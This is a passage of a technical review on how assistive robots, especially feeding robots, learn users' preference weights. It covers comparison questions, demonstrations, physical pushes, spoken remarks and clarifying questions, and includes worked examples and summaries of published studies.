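This regret is a ratio of costs, whereas regret in the feeding example was a difference in points. The robot adds the same ratio with the candidates' roles reversed, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both candidates, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result. If the spill-averse candidate (9, 1) and the force-averse candidate (1, 9) are both plausible, asking the user to compare firm with light is valuable, because the wrong choice would have a cost of 36 instead of 4 for either user, a ratio of 9.

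The two criteria disagree when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects behaviour. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights down to (6, 4) or (4, 6), with equal probabilities and b at 1. Asking the user to compare firm with light would then yield almost a full bit, close to the most any comparison can yield. But the original middle way is best for both candidates, at a cost of 10, so the answer would not change how the robot feeds anyone. Both ratios equal 1, and a robot that chooses questions by regret has no reason to ask another. The answer would matter only in a different situation, such as when the robot can't deliver a food the middle way.

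In simulations with up to ten questions, Wilde and colleagues compared their regret method with information gain. On a driving task with four features, both methods learned equally good behaviour, though the regret method's weights were less accurate. On a navigation task with 19 weights, both estimated the weights equally badly. Even so, nearly all the regret runs found the user's best path after five questions, while the paths from information gain were still about 15 per cent worse than the best path on average after eight. The regret questions were also easier to answer. On the driving task, the simulated users had an average 94 per cent chance of answering them correctly, against 84 per cent with information gain.

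Wilde and colleagues also tested whether the error in the learned path or in the learned weights predicts a robot's error in new situations. On the four-feature driving task, the path error predicted the error in new traffic situations well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for the weight error. On the navigation task, neither was predictive, because each weight applied to one area of the map and a new route crossed different areas. A feeding robot's penalties are more like the driving features, since spills and force matter at every meal.

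All these users were simulated. The method also has to find the best trajectory for every candidate set of weights, and Wilde and colleagues used 200 candidates for driving. If each candidate took hours of training, this would be impractical for a care robot, which would need one policy that worked for many weights.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's effort from each question's information gain, and stop asking when even the best question scores below zero. They prove that this is the best time to stop if the aim is to maximize the information gained minus the penalties. If the penalty is 0.2 bits and the best available question, which compares one spill with one unit of force, would yield 0.11 bits, the robot should not ask it. The designer still has to decide how many bits to subtract for a minute of a tired person's attention.

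### Starting from a demonstration

Before it has any evidence, a robot has to begin with very broad questions. A demonstration can narrow the possibilities first. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref that turns demonstrations into a starting posterior and then refines it with comparisons. They assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories they value highly. For penalties, this becomes

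$$P(w \mid \text{demonstration}) \propto \exp\!\big(-b_D\; w \cdot \Phi_{\text{demo}}\big)\,P(w)$$

where $b_D$ measures how consistently people demonstrate what they want. It should be low, because steering a robot arm is hard. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further, use 0.02 in most of their experiments.

Suppose someone demonstrates the firm way of feeding. The spill-averse weights (9, 1) give it a cost of 4, and the force-averse weights (1, 9) give it a cost of 36. With a coefficient of 0.02 for the demonstration, the probability that the user is spill-averse rises from 50 to 65 per cent. If the user then picks firm over the original middle way, with b at 0.1 as before, the probability rises to 95 per cent. The same answer without the demonstration raised it to 90 per cent.

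The gain was larger in Palan and colleagues' simulations. A robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons estimated the weights about as well as a robot given only comparisons, 30 of them for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. The demonstrations came from a program that knew the true weights, so a person's might help less. Three demonstrations gave worse results than one on the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

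Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a method that learned from five demonstrations alone. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred training with it. Several had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. When trained on demonstrations alone, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the target at all, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations. It didn't test comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes from simulated users.

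Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, when the robot chooses questions by information gain, taking demonstrations first yields at least as much information as taking them last. This is because a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose more informative questions once it has one. In their simulations, the order made only a small difference.

Palan and colleagues also kept the demonstration as one of the options. The user ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one is kept for the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, 10 of these questions did as well as far more than 25 ordinary ones after a bad demonstration, and as well as about 20 after a good one. Asking for a full ranking also helped by itself, since ranking three trajectories taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

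For a feeding robot, the person demonstrating may well be a carer, because many users can't lift a spoon. The starting posterior would then describe how the carer feeds people, which may differ from how the user wants to be fed. Even people who can demonstrate a task don't always want a robot to copy them. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted their autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. A low $b_D$ lets later answers correct such mismatches.

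### Making better questions

A rule for scoring questions is useful only if the robot has good questions to score. In Palan and colleagues' study, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question, a new pair of trajectories, and several complained.

Bıyık and Sadigh reduce the waiting by preparing questions in batches. The robot can't use the answer to one question when choosing the next in the same batch, so it needs more questions overall. It also has to avoid filling the batch with near-duplicates. Their most elaborate method starts with a large set of informative questions, finds the two most similar, discards the less informative one and repeats until the batch is the right size. They prove that this method removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best one-at-a-time strategy would, if it asks b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is now the batch size. Guaranteeing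 a 95 per cent share with batches of 10 therefore takes 30 times as many questions. The guarantee is weak both because it requires so many questions and because, as Bıyık and colleagues later pointed out, removing volume is not the same as learning.

The situation may also prevent the robot from learning the user's preferences. If the bowl is right under the user's chin, a fast spoon and a careful one may both arrive without spilling, and then no pair of trajectories will reveal how much the user minds spills. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot change the situation as well as the trajectories, using an inner and an outer loop.

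The inner loop, called counterfactual reasoning, samples weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it works out how the robot should behave if those were the user's true weights. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of the resulting trajectories and returns the pair with the highest gain. Each trajectory would make sense to a user with some set of weights, unlike the random movements that some earlier methods showed people.

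To design the environment, the outer loop proposes a setting, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table, runs the inner loop there and records how informative the best question was. It then uses a statistical model of these results to choose which setting to try next, a technique known as Bayesian optimization. The user sees only the most informative question found, and nobody has to build its imagined setting.

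Tung and colleagues tested this on ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured the correlation between the rewards given by the true and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | What the robot could change | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee over a cluttered table | Positions of the objects | 0.979 |
| Delivering food through streets | Road surfaces | 0.906 |

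The correlation passed 0.95 within 4 questions for landing and 10 for the table. Removing either loop made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse, except in the street task, where random trajectories in random environments stayed competitive. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so they were more varied but also harder for people to interpret.

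That difference showed in a study with 25 people aged 20 to 39, who answered six questions per task with each method.

| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Policy trained on the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Median correlation, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

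The difference between CRED's correlation and that of each other method was statistically significant, except for the random method on the table. Six questions is a realistic number for somebody who tires easily, and 0.97 is very good for so few.

The participants, however, followed assigned preferences instead of their own. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads, then compared the estimates with weights chosen to match those instructions. In the street task, participants were told only that crossing grass might use more energy, but the researchers' weights penalized a stretch of grass nearly three times as much as a paved stretch of the same length. Part of the gap between 0.78 and 1 may therefore come from people who understood the instructions differently. Participants also judged arrows drawn on pictures, which can show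 a route across a table but not how hard a spoon will press on a user's lip.

### How many questions are enough?

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give a mathematical guarantee for a method in which the user compares whole policies. Comparing single trajectories can mislead when one policy randomly produces excellent or terrible results and another is always mediocre, because two attempts don't show how often each result occurs.

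Users can't judge a policy from a list of states and actions, so Shao and colleagues summarize it with a small set of trajectories and their probabilities. The summary needs at most k + 1 trajectories to reproduce the policy's average results on k objectives exactly. A user might see one mouthful labelled "nine times out of ten" and another labelled "one time out of ten". A random sample of attempts could easily leave out a rare accident, which may be what the user cares about most.

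The method uses doing nothing as the baseline for comparing policies. Suppose each mouthful earns points for cleanliness and gentleness, and a skipped mouthful earns none. The firm policy earns 8 points for cleanliness and 2 for gentleness, while the light policy earns 2 and 8. If the user's true weights are 3 for cleanliness and 1 for gentleness, the firm policy is worth 26 to them and the light policy is worth 14. The user can't distinguish policies whose values differ by 0.7 or less.

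1. The robot asks about firm against light, and the user picks firm, which becomes the benchmark.
2. It then offers the light policy against a mixture that feeds the firm way half the time and otherwise skips the mouthful. The mixture is worth 13, so the user picks light.
3. It raises the firm share to 75 per cent (worth 19.5), and the user picks the mixture. At 62.5 per cent (16.25), they pick the mixture again.
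4. At 56.25 per cent the mixture is worth 14.6, and the user can't tell the difference.

Light is therefore worth about 0.5625 times as much as firm. If x is the weight on cleanliness and y is the weight on gentleness, then 2x + 8y = 0.5625(8x + 2y), so x is 2.75 times y. The true ratio is 3, and the robot needed five answers to get this close.

With more objectives, the robot finds further policies whose results are not combinations of those it already has, and repeats the search for each. Each search halves the range at every step, so the total number of comparisons is

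$$O\!\left(k \log \frac{k}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where ε is the smallest difference the user can notice, 0.7 in the example. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give an actual number of questions, but it shows that the number grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

The guarantee on the quality of the resulting policy is less comforting. In the basic version, the user's loss is at most of order

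$$\left(\sqrt{k}+1\right)^{d+14/3}\epsilon^{1/3}$$

where d, which is at most k, counts how many independent directions the policies' results span. With seven objectives and d also equal to seven, the first factor is more than three million. A second version of the method replaces it with $k^{13/6}$, or about 70, but someone has to set an extra parameter well in advance. In both versions, the cube root means that a user must notice differences eight times as small to halve the bound. Shao and colleagues don't know whether that can be improved.

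The assumptions are also demanding. The robot must already know, at least approximately, how its actions affect the world, but a robot still learning to hold a spoon doesn't. The user's value must be a weighted sum of the objectives, with no negative weights. Doing nothing must score zero on every objective, and no behavior may score below zero. Penalties for spilling or for pressing on someone don't fit this requirement, because a robot that never moves gets the best possible score on both. A designer would have to convert them into points that the robot can earn only by delivering a mouthful, as in the example.

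Finally, the user must answer correctly whenever the difference is larger than ε. If the user in the example had picked light by mistake when the firm share was 75 per cent, the search would never have gone below 75 per cent again. The estimated ratio would have been near 1.6 instead of 3, even if every later answer had been correct. A robot that kept a posterior could have recovered from the same mistake, but it would have had to ask more questions.

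## Can users change the weights by pushing or talking to the robot?

A user whose lip hurts will push the spoon away or say "too hard" in the middle of the task, without waiting for the next comparison query. Both reactions are evidence about the preference weights.

Most robot arms make no use of a push. The usual method for arms that work near people, *impedance control*, makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the path when they let go. If the path is the problem, they have to push again at every mouthful.

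### From a push to new weights

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as a sign that the robot's weights are wrong. While the user is pushing, their robot repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the trajectory the user wants by bending its planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the points near the push move along with it.
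2. It adds up the penalties along the planned and the bent trajectory.
3. It changes the weights in favour of the bent one.
4. It plans a new trajectory for the new weights and continues the task.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Write $\Phi_R$ for the penalty totals of the robot's planned trajectory and $\Phi_H$ for those of the bent one. Losey and colleagues assume that people push toward trajectories they value more, but not further than they need to, because pushing takes effort. After an approximation that avoids summing over every possible trajectory, this gives

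$$P(\text{push} \mid w) \approx \exp\!\big(U_H - U_R - \lambda d^2\big)$$

where $U_H$ and $U_R$ are the values of the two trajectories under weights w, d is the distance between them, and λ measures how much people dislike the effort. The prior is a bell curve around the old weights with variance α. Only the penalties depend on w, so the most probable weights are the ones that maximize

$$-\,w\cdot(\Phi_H-\Phi_R)\;-\;\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert w-w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

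The first term favours weights that make the bent trajectory cheaper, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\Phi_H-\Phi_R)$$

Each weight moves in the opposite direction to the change in its penalty total. If the push made a penalty smaller, its weight rises, because the user probably minds that penalty more than the robot had assumed. The variance α is now the step size, so a designer who has little confidence in the starting weights should choose a larger α.

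Suppose both weights are 1 and α is 0.1. The robot plans to deliver a mouthful with 4 units of force and no spills. The user's push lowers the force to 1 but spills one piece of food. The force weight becomes 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the spill weight becomes 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

This change in the weights can be enough to change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the planned way is quicker than the gentler, bent way and earns 2.5 more points of task reward. With the old weights, the penalties are 4 points for the planned way and 2 for the bent way. The difference is less than 2.5, so the robot was right to prefer the planned way. With the new weights, the penalties are 5.2 and 2.2. The difference is now 3 points, which is more than the extra task reward, so the robot switches to the bent way for the rest of the meal.

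Users can make fewer corrections, with less effort, when the robot changes its weights instead of only its path. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot that updated its weights stopped carrying coffee over a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only changed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the user.

To update quickly enough to respond to a person's pushes, the method stores a single best estimate of the weights instead of a posterior, so the robot has no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The formula also lets weights become negative. Eleven pushes that each caused a spill would bring the spill weight to −0.1, and the robot would then be rewarded for dropping food. A designer would have to add a lower limit to prevent this.

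### Updating one weight at a time

The spill weight probably dropped from 1 to 0.9 because the spoon tipped by accident, since robot arms are awkward to push. The user may instead have accepted a spill in exchange for a softer spoon. If the tip was an accident, the robot lowered the spill weight for someone who hates spills, which Losey and colleagues call *unintended learning*.

To fix this, they assume that each push is meant to change only one thing. The robot finds the penalty whose total changed the most and updates only that penalty's weight.

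| | Force weight | Spill weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 1 | 1 |
| After updating both weights | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| After updating one weight | 1.3 | 1 |

A user can still change two things by pushing twice. The rule needs penalties on comparable scales, so Losey and colleagues normalize them. If a programmer measured force in kilonewtons, the push in the example would change force by 0.003 and spills by 1. The robot would then lower the spill weight and learn nothing about force.

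Updating one weight instead of all of them helped a simulated user who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull it toward their own body by accident. This user had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when it updated all the weights. The two rules did equally well with a simulated user who pushed perfectly.

### Tests with people

Losey and colleagues first compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that used impedance control. Ten people, aged 18 to 34, pushed a seven-jointed arm that was carrying a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table or over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot, and its movements were closer to the desired ones. They rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the robot that used impedance control.

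Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would "seem to fall into another mode". That could be a serious problem if the robot were holding a spoon near someone's face.

The comparison also favored the learning robot, since the other robot could not learn and each task had only one unknown weight. A second study, with 12 people, compared the two update rules on two tasks. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and angle were wrong.

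| | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one weight at a time | Fewer with one weight at a time |
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better with one weight at a time |
| Error in the final height | Larger with one weight at a time | Smaller with one weight at a time |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

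Participants also said they had to undo fewer mistakes when the robot updated one weight at a time. The rule therefore reduced unintended learning, but unlike in the simulation, it didn't save people any measurable effort. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, and this may have affected both their ratings and how they pushed.

In both studies, the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the desired movement. The results show that people can use pushes to communicate a preference they have just seen. Someone who is eating may have a vaguer idea of what they want.

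### Pushes that belong together

Even a well-judged push can mislead the robot if it is only half of the correction the user intends. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push moves the bag in the right direction but squeezes it, and a push on the other arm then restores its shape. A robot that interprets each push separately infers from the first one that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed.

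Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate weight vector:

$$D(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho^{\,K-k}\,U_w(\xi_k)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert u_k\rVert^2$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the trajectory after push k, $u_k$ is the push, ρ gives recent trajectories more influence, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The robot compares this score with the best score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same candidate weights. A candidate is plausible if the person's pushes came close to that best score. Somebody who didn't mind squeezing the bag would have had no reason to make the second push, so weights that don't penalize squeezing become less likely.

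Nine people corrected the two arms, five times each, and the robot inferred which of three weight vectors they were following. It was right 82 per cent of the time using the whole sequence of corrections and 53 per cent using only the final trajectory. When it treated the pushes as independent, it was right 31 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Fifteen other people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence, so using the whole sequence helps mainly when people can't fix everything at once. Finding the best possible scores takes a lot of computation, which Li and colleagues do in advance for a limited set of candidates.

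The timing of a correction might also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. They trained a model to predict when people would intervene, then used it to infer from a correction's timing where the person wanted the block. Timing improved the estimate early in a correction, when the robot had data only on where the person had grabbed it and which way they were pulling. This improvement disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, and timing did not help when the robot already had data on where the person had let go.

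This is only mildly encouraging for a feeding robot, because complaints about force probably come at the very end of the movement, when the spoon touches the mouth, and because Wang and colleagues estimated a location, not preference weights. The timing of a push might indicate which penalty the user had in mind (speed if early, force if late), but their study didn't test that. Another reason for caution is that, in an earlier study by the same group, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

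### Removing one person's corrections

In a care home, several people may push the same robot. One of them might later withdraw consent, or staff might discover that a carer has been teaching it to feed people too roughly. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied whether an operator can remove one person's influence. The simulated robots learned to copy corrected actions instead of estimating weights, and three programs acted as the users. The goal was to get the robot that would have existed if the removed user had never taken part, which the researchers could compute by running everything again without that user.

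The result depended on how users corrected the robot. If they took over completely, the operator could repeat the other users' training sessions in their original order and get as close to the goal as random variation in training allowed. Deleting the person's data and training once on everything else did worse because it lost the order of the sessions.

When users only nudged the robot, none of the methods reached the goal for nudges of intermediate strength. A nudge that moves the robot 30 per cent of the way toward what the user wants leaves 70 per cent of the robot's own action in the record. The removed person had helped shape that action and had also changed which situations the other users saw and corrected.

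Continuing without the user did not fully remove their influence either. A simulated user taught the robot to prefer one of two routes, and the robot then took that route 66 percentage points more often than the goal robot. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other route, the difference was still 10 points because the old corrections remained in the training data. Deleting those corrections reduced the difference to 1 point.

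A push on a feeding arm is closer to a nudge than to a takeover, because the altered trajectory is still mostly the robot's own plan. Updates under Losey and colleagues' rule add up, so an operator could subtract one person's updates from the weights. But other users were pushing a robot that this person had already changed, so some of their influence would probably remain. Keeping a detailed log for this purpose also creates a privacy problem. Pathak and Krishna point out that the log contains the removed person's data, so the operator has to delete it afterwards.

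### From a remark to a weight vector

A remark can name the fault that a push leaves the robot to guess, but "keep away from me" contains no numbers. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use language models to supply them for a mobile robot:

1. A model that accepts images describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is present.
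2. A language model turns the user's remark into a rule in plain English, such as staying far from people in the kitchen. It stores the rule and can later change or delete it. Rules may not conflict with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions.
3. A language model reads the scene and the stored rules and produces four weights between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

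The policy takes the weights as an input, so the robot changes its behaviour without retraining. The user can read the rules, whereas most people could not interpret a list of four numbers.

To check the numbers, the researchers wrote target weights for 27 scenes and compared them with those from four language models. The average error was 0.10 for the best model and 0.44 for the worst. Always answering 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.5, so the worst model was of little use. The test measures agreement with the researchers' interpretation of a remark, which may differ from what the speaker meant.

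They then tried the system on a real robot, with five runs for each request.

| Place | Request | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Stay away from people | Distance | 1.01 m | 1.25 m |
| Office | Go slowly near people | Speed | 0.23 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Kitchen | Stay away from people | Distance | 1.42 m | 2.01 m |
| Kitchen | Take the shortest route | Length of route | 3.26 m | 2.96 m |
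| Supermarket | Stay away from people | Distance | 0.94 m | 1.23 m |
| Supermarket | Stay away from glass bottles | Distance | 0.94 m | 1.06 m |

Every request moved the intended measure in the right direction, but some had side effects. When the robot took the shorter route in the kitchen, its average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14, which would have annoyed anyone who asked for the shortest route because they were in a hurry.

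In a study, 24 people described their preferences for pictures of rooms and rated the resulting rules. The rules from the two language models scored 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret. The robot never acted on these participants' preferences, so the ratings don't show whether it would have done what they wanted.

This approach is slow. On average, describing the scene took almost 10 seconds, updating the rules took 6, and producing the weights took 3. Meanwhile, the robot keeps moving with its old weights. That may be acceptable for a robot crossing a room, but a person with a spoon pressing on their lip can't wait 19 seconds. The image model can also report a person who isn't there or miss one who is, and the weights then change for no good reason.

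### Preferences in the user's own words

Few people with paralysis have taken part in this research. Shankar and colleagues studied 10, who had conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, spinal cord injury or stroke. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in varying order.

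The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. Describing preferences freely, by speaking or typing, took 6 minutes and 16 seconds, with answers from 4 to 226 words long. Participants had to abandon the comparisons after half an hour. They rated free description as less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload. They also rated it as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took longer. Its average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher than the questionnaire's, mostly because one participant was exhausted from just having done the comparisons.

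This is good evidence against asking people to compare every possible pair, but weaker evidence against comparisons in general. Tung and colleagues got useful estimates from six well-chosen questions, though their participants had no reported paralysis. Nobody has compared six such questions with six minutes of talking.

To turn the descriptions into robot behaviour, a language model first sorted each remark into categories that occupational therapists use. This was meant to show, for instance, whether someone wanted a slower robot because of a physical limitation or because they felt unsafe. The model then wrote a default setting with exceptions, such as a medium distance that becomes large when the robot approaches the user's side, and converted these into decision trees. The program did this ten times, and a second language model picked the version with the fewest structural errors.

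Two experts checked all 42 preferences that the model had inferred and found that the trees represented each one correctly. Three occupational therapists judged the resulting behaviour safe and faithful to what the users had said, and the users largely agreed that the settings suited them. But they were judging descriptions, because no robot carried out the trees. The trees also contain settings such as "low" and "medium" instead of weights, so they don't specify how much extra distance would justify a slower meal. The researchers deliberately left out feeding.

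### Who can push, and who can speak

The robot can measure the direction and size of a push, but it has to guess the reason for it. A remark like "too hard" gives the reason, but the robot still doesn't know how many spills the user would accept for a softer spoon. A robot could combine the two by using the remark to choose which weight to update and the push to decide how far. This would replace the rule of picking the penalty that changed most, which is only a guess about what the user meant. None of the studies described here tested this combination.

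*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines pushes with demonstrations and rankings, but not with speech. It trains a neural network to score trajectories without a fixed list of penalties. A push can then teach the robot about a fault that no designer listed, whereas a robot with a fixed list would attribute the push to one of its existing penalties. However, the network contains no preference weights that a user or carer could read and adjust.

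Pushing is fast, but the user needs an arm that can reach and move the robot. The participants in Losey and colleagues' studies were members of a university community, none older than 34. Shankar and colleagues' participants averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard scale of physical independence, and some of them probably could not push a robot. Speaking takes less physical ability, but Shankar and colleagues included only people who could speak or type. The language model handled small transcription errors from participants with mildly slurred speech. Nobody tested it with people whose speech is severely impaired, or who spell out words slowly with a communication aid.

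These users may find it easier to choose between two options than to describe what they want in their own words, because they can answer with a single yes-or-no signal. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot similarly responds to a vague request by suggesting likely tasks, based on what the user has been doing and usually wants help with.

### When should the robot ask?

If a user says "be careful", the robot could ask whether they mean the spills or the force. Questions take effort to answer, so it should ask only when the answer is worth the trouble. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compare two numbers:

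$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of acting after the answer}\big] - \text{cost of asking and answering}$$

and $V_{\text{act}}$, the expected value of acting immediately. The robot asks if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is larger. Wilde and colleagues' regret method also ignores questions whose answers wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, and Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a cost for each question. What this rule adds is the possibility that the user will correct the robot anyway.

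The original feeding example shows the effect. The robot assigns equal probability to the user being spill-averse or force-averse. The middle way of feeding is worth 40 points to either user, and the extreme that suits the user, firm or light, is worth 46. Suppose a question lowers the user's score by 3 points, and a user who can push the spoon gets the right way of feeding after one push, which lowers their score by 4 points, including the discomfort before it.

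| | User who can't push | User who can push |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40, using the middle way | 44, using the firm way and relying on a push if it is wrong |
| Ask first | 46 − 3 = 43 | 46 − 3 = 43 |

The robot is equally uncertain about both users, but it should ask only the one who can't push. It doesn't need to ask the other user, because the firm way is right half the time, and then no push is needed.

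Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated household tasks, such as cooking for someone with an unstated preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, it satisfied 59 per cent of those users' preferences and 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A language model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it afterwards. Ordinary language models tended to ask for less clarification when they reasoned more, and the extra reasoning did not consistently improve their answers.

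Language models played the users in both tests, and the preferences concerned what to cook or answer, not how hard a spoon should press. The method also looks only one question ahead, and someone has to decide how many points to deduct for asking. For a person who spells out each answer with their eyes, the deduction might be 8 points instead of 3. Asking would then be worth 38 points, less than the 40 from the middle way. If that person can't push the spoon either, the robot should feed them the middle way without asking, and it will learn nothing about their weights from pushes or answers.

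## Can the robot infer the weights while it is still learning, without asking?

A user who can't push the spoon and finds questions exhausting may still lean toward the food, turn away or close their mouth early. Qin and colleagues try to learn preference weights from ordinary interaction like this, using only the robot's practice attempts.

### Two learners with different rewards

The user in the study is a program that moves a simulated body. PPO trains the user's policy alongside the robot's. The user's policy receives the full reward, with the true weights, while the robot's policy receives only the task reward at first. Each observes its own body and some information about the other, but the robot never observes the weights or the user's score.

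The weights can therefore affect the robot only through what the user does. A user that minds spills might learn to hold its head where less food lands on it, and one that minds force might learn to pull back from a fast spoon.

The robot has two extra modules. The first uses the recent joint positions of both bodies to predict the user's joint positions over the next few time steps, and the robot's policy receives this prediction as an additional input. The module predicts 10 steps (one second) ahead for the first 50 steps of an attempt, 8 steps ahead for the next 50, and 5 steps ahead after that, because a spoon close to the mouth needs only small, immediate adjustments. It learns by comparing its predictions with the user's actual movements, so it needs no information about preferences.

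The second module estimates the weights by taking the penalty totals from recent attempts and sampling weight vectors with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, the family of methods that includes the Metropolis algorithm. Qin and colleagues say they follow Palan and colleagues, whose rule makes a weight vector more probable the less it penalizes a demonstration. Palan and colleagues applied the rule to demonstrations from a person steering the robot, whereas Qin and colleagues apply it to the practice attempts that PPO has stored for its updates.

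The module then blends the new estimate with the old one:

$$P_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,P_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{recent}}$$

With γ at 0.3, everything older than the last three updates makes up less than 3 per cent of the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, an attempt from the first hour would count as much as one from the last hour.

Finally, the robot adds the estimated penalties to its reward only after it has reached a certain success rate, and it scales them according to its latest success rate. Qin and colleagues don't give the threshold or the scaling formula, so anyone reproducing the method would have to guess both.

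### One training cycle

A cycle has four steps:

1. The robot and the user attempt the task several times. At every time step, the first module predicts the user's movement, and both policies choose their actions.
2. The program scores each attempt twice, once for the user with the true weights and once for the robot with the estimated weights, after the gate has scaled them.
3. Every few cycles, the stored attempts update both modules.
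4. PPO updates the robot's policy with the robot's score and the user's policy with the user's score.

Suppose the user's true weights are 9 for spills and 1 for force, while the robot's current estimates are 0.8 and 0.6. An attempt earns 50 points of task reward, spills two pieces of food and applies one unit of excess force. The user scores it 50 − 18 − 1 = 31. The robot scores it 50 while the gate is closed and 50 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 47.8 once the gate is fully open. With the lower score, PPO makes the robot slightly less likely to repeat the attempt than it would have been with the task reward alone. Both the robot and the user have changed slightly by the start of the next cycle.

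Training took about 12 hours for feeding and 24 for bed bathing. No person took part at any stage.

### What improved

The table shows the feeding results, averaged over the four simulated users. Higher user reward and lower penalties are better.

| Robot | User's reward | Spills | Force away from the mouth | High force | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, task reward only | 109.1 | 2.67 | 1.42 | 4.65 | 98.8% |
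| PPO with the user's true reward | 116.0 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 100% |
| Both modules | 118.7 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 100% |

Two other learning algorithms did worse than plain PPO. TD3 reached 87.1, and MADDPG, which is meant for several agents learning together, succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts.

The method also helped on other tasks. In bed bathing, where the robot wipes the user's arm, the success rate rose from 15 per cent with plain PPO to 60 per cent. In the drinking task, the spill penalty fell from 53 to 16.5. The researchers repeated the feeding task with four robot arms, and the user's reward rose on all of them, by 27 points on one but only 3 on another.

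These percentages probably come from few attempts. They are all consistent with 20 attempts per simulated user, in which case 98.8 per cent means one failure in 80, and the bathing result means 12 successes instead of 3. The improvement in bathing is hard to attribute to luck within those attempts. But reinforcement learning results can also vary between training runs, and the tables don't show how much these did.

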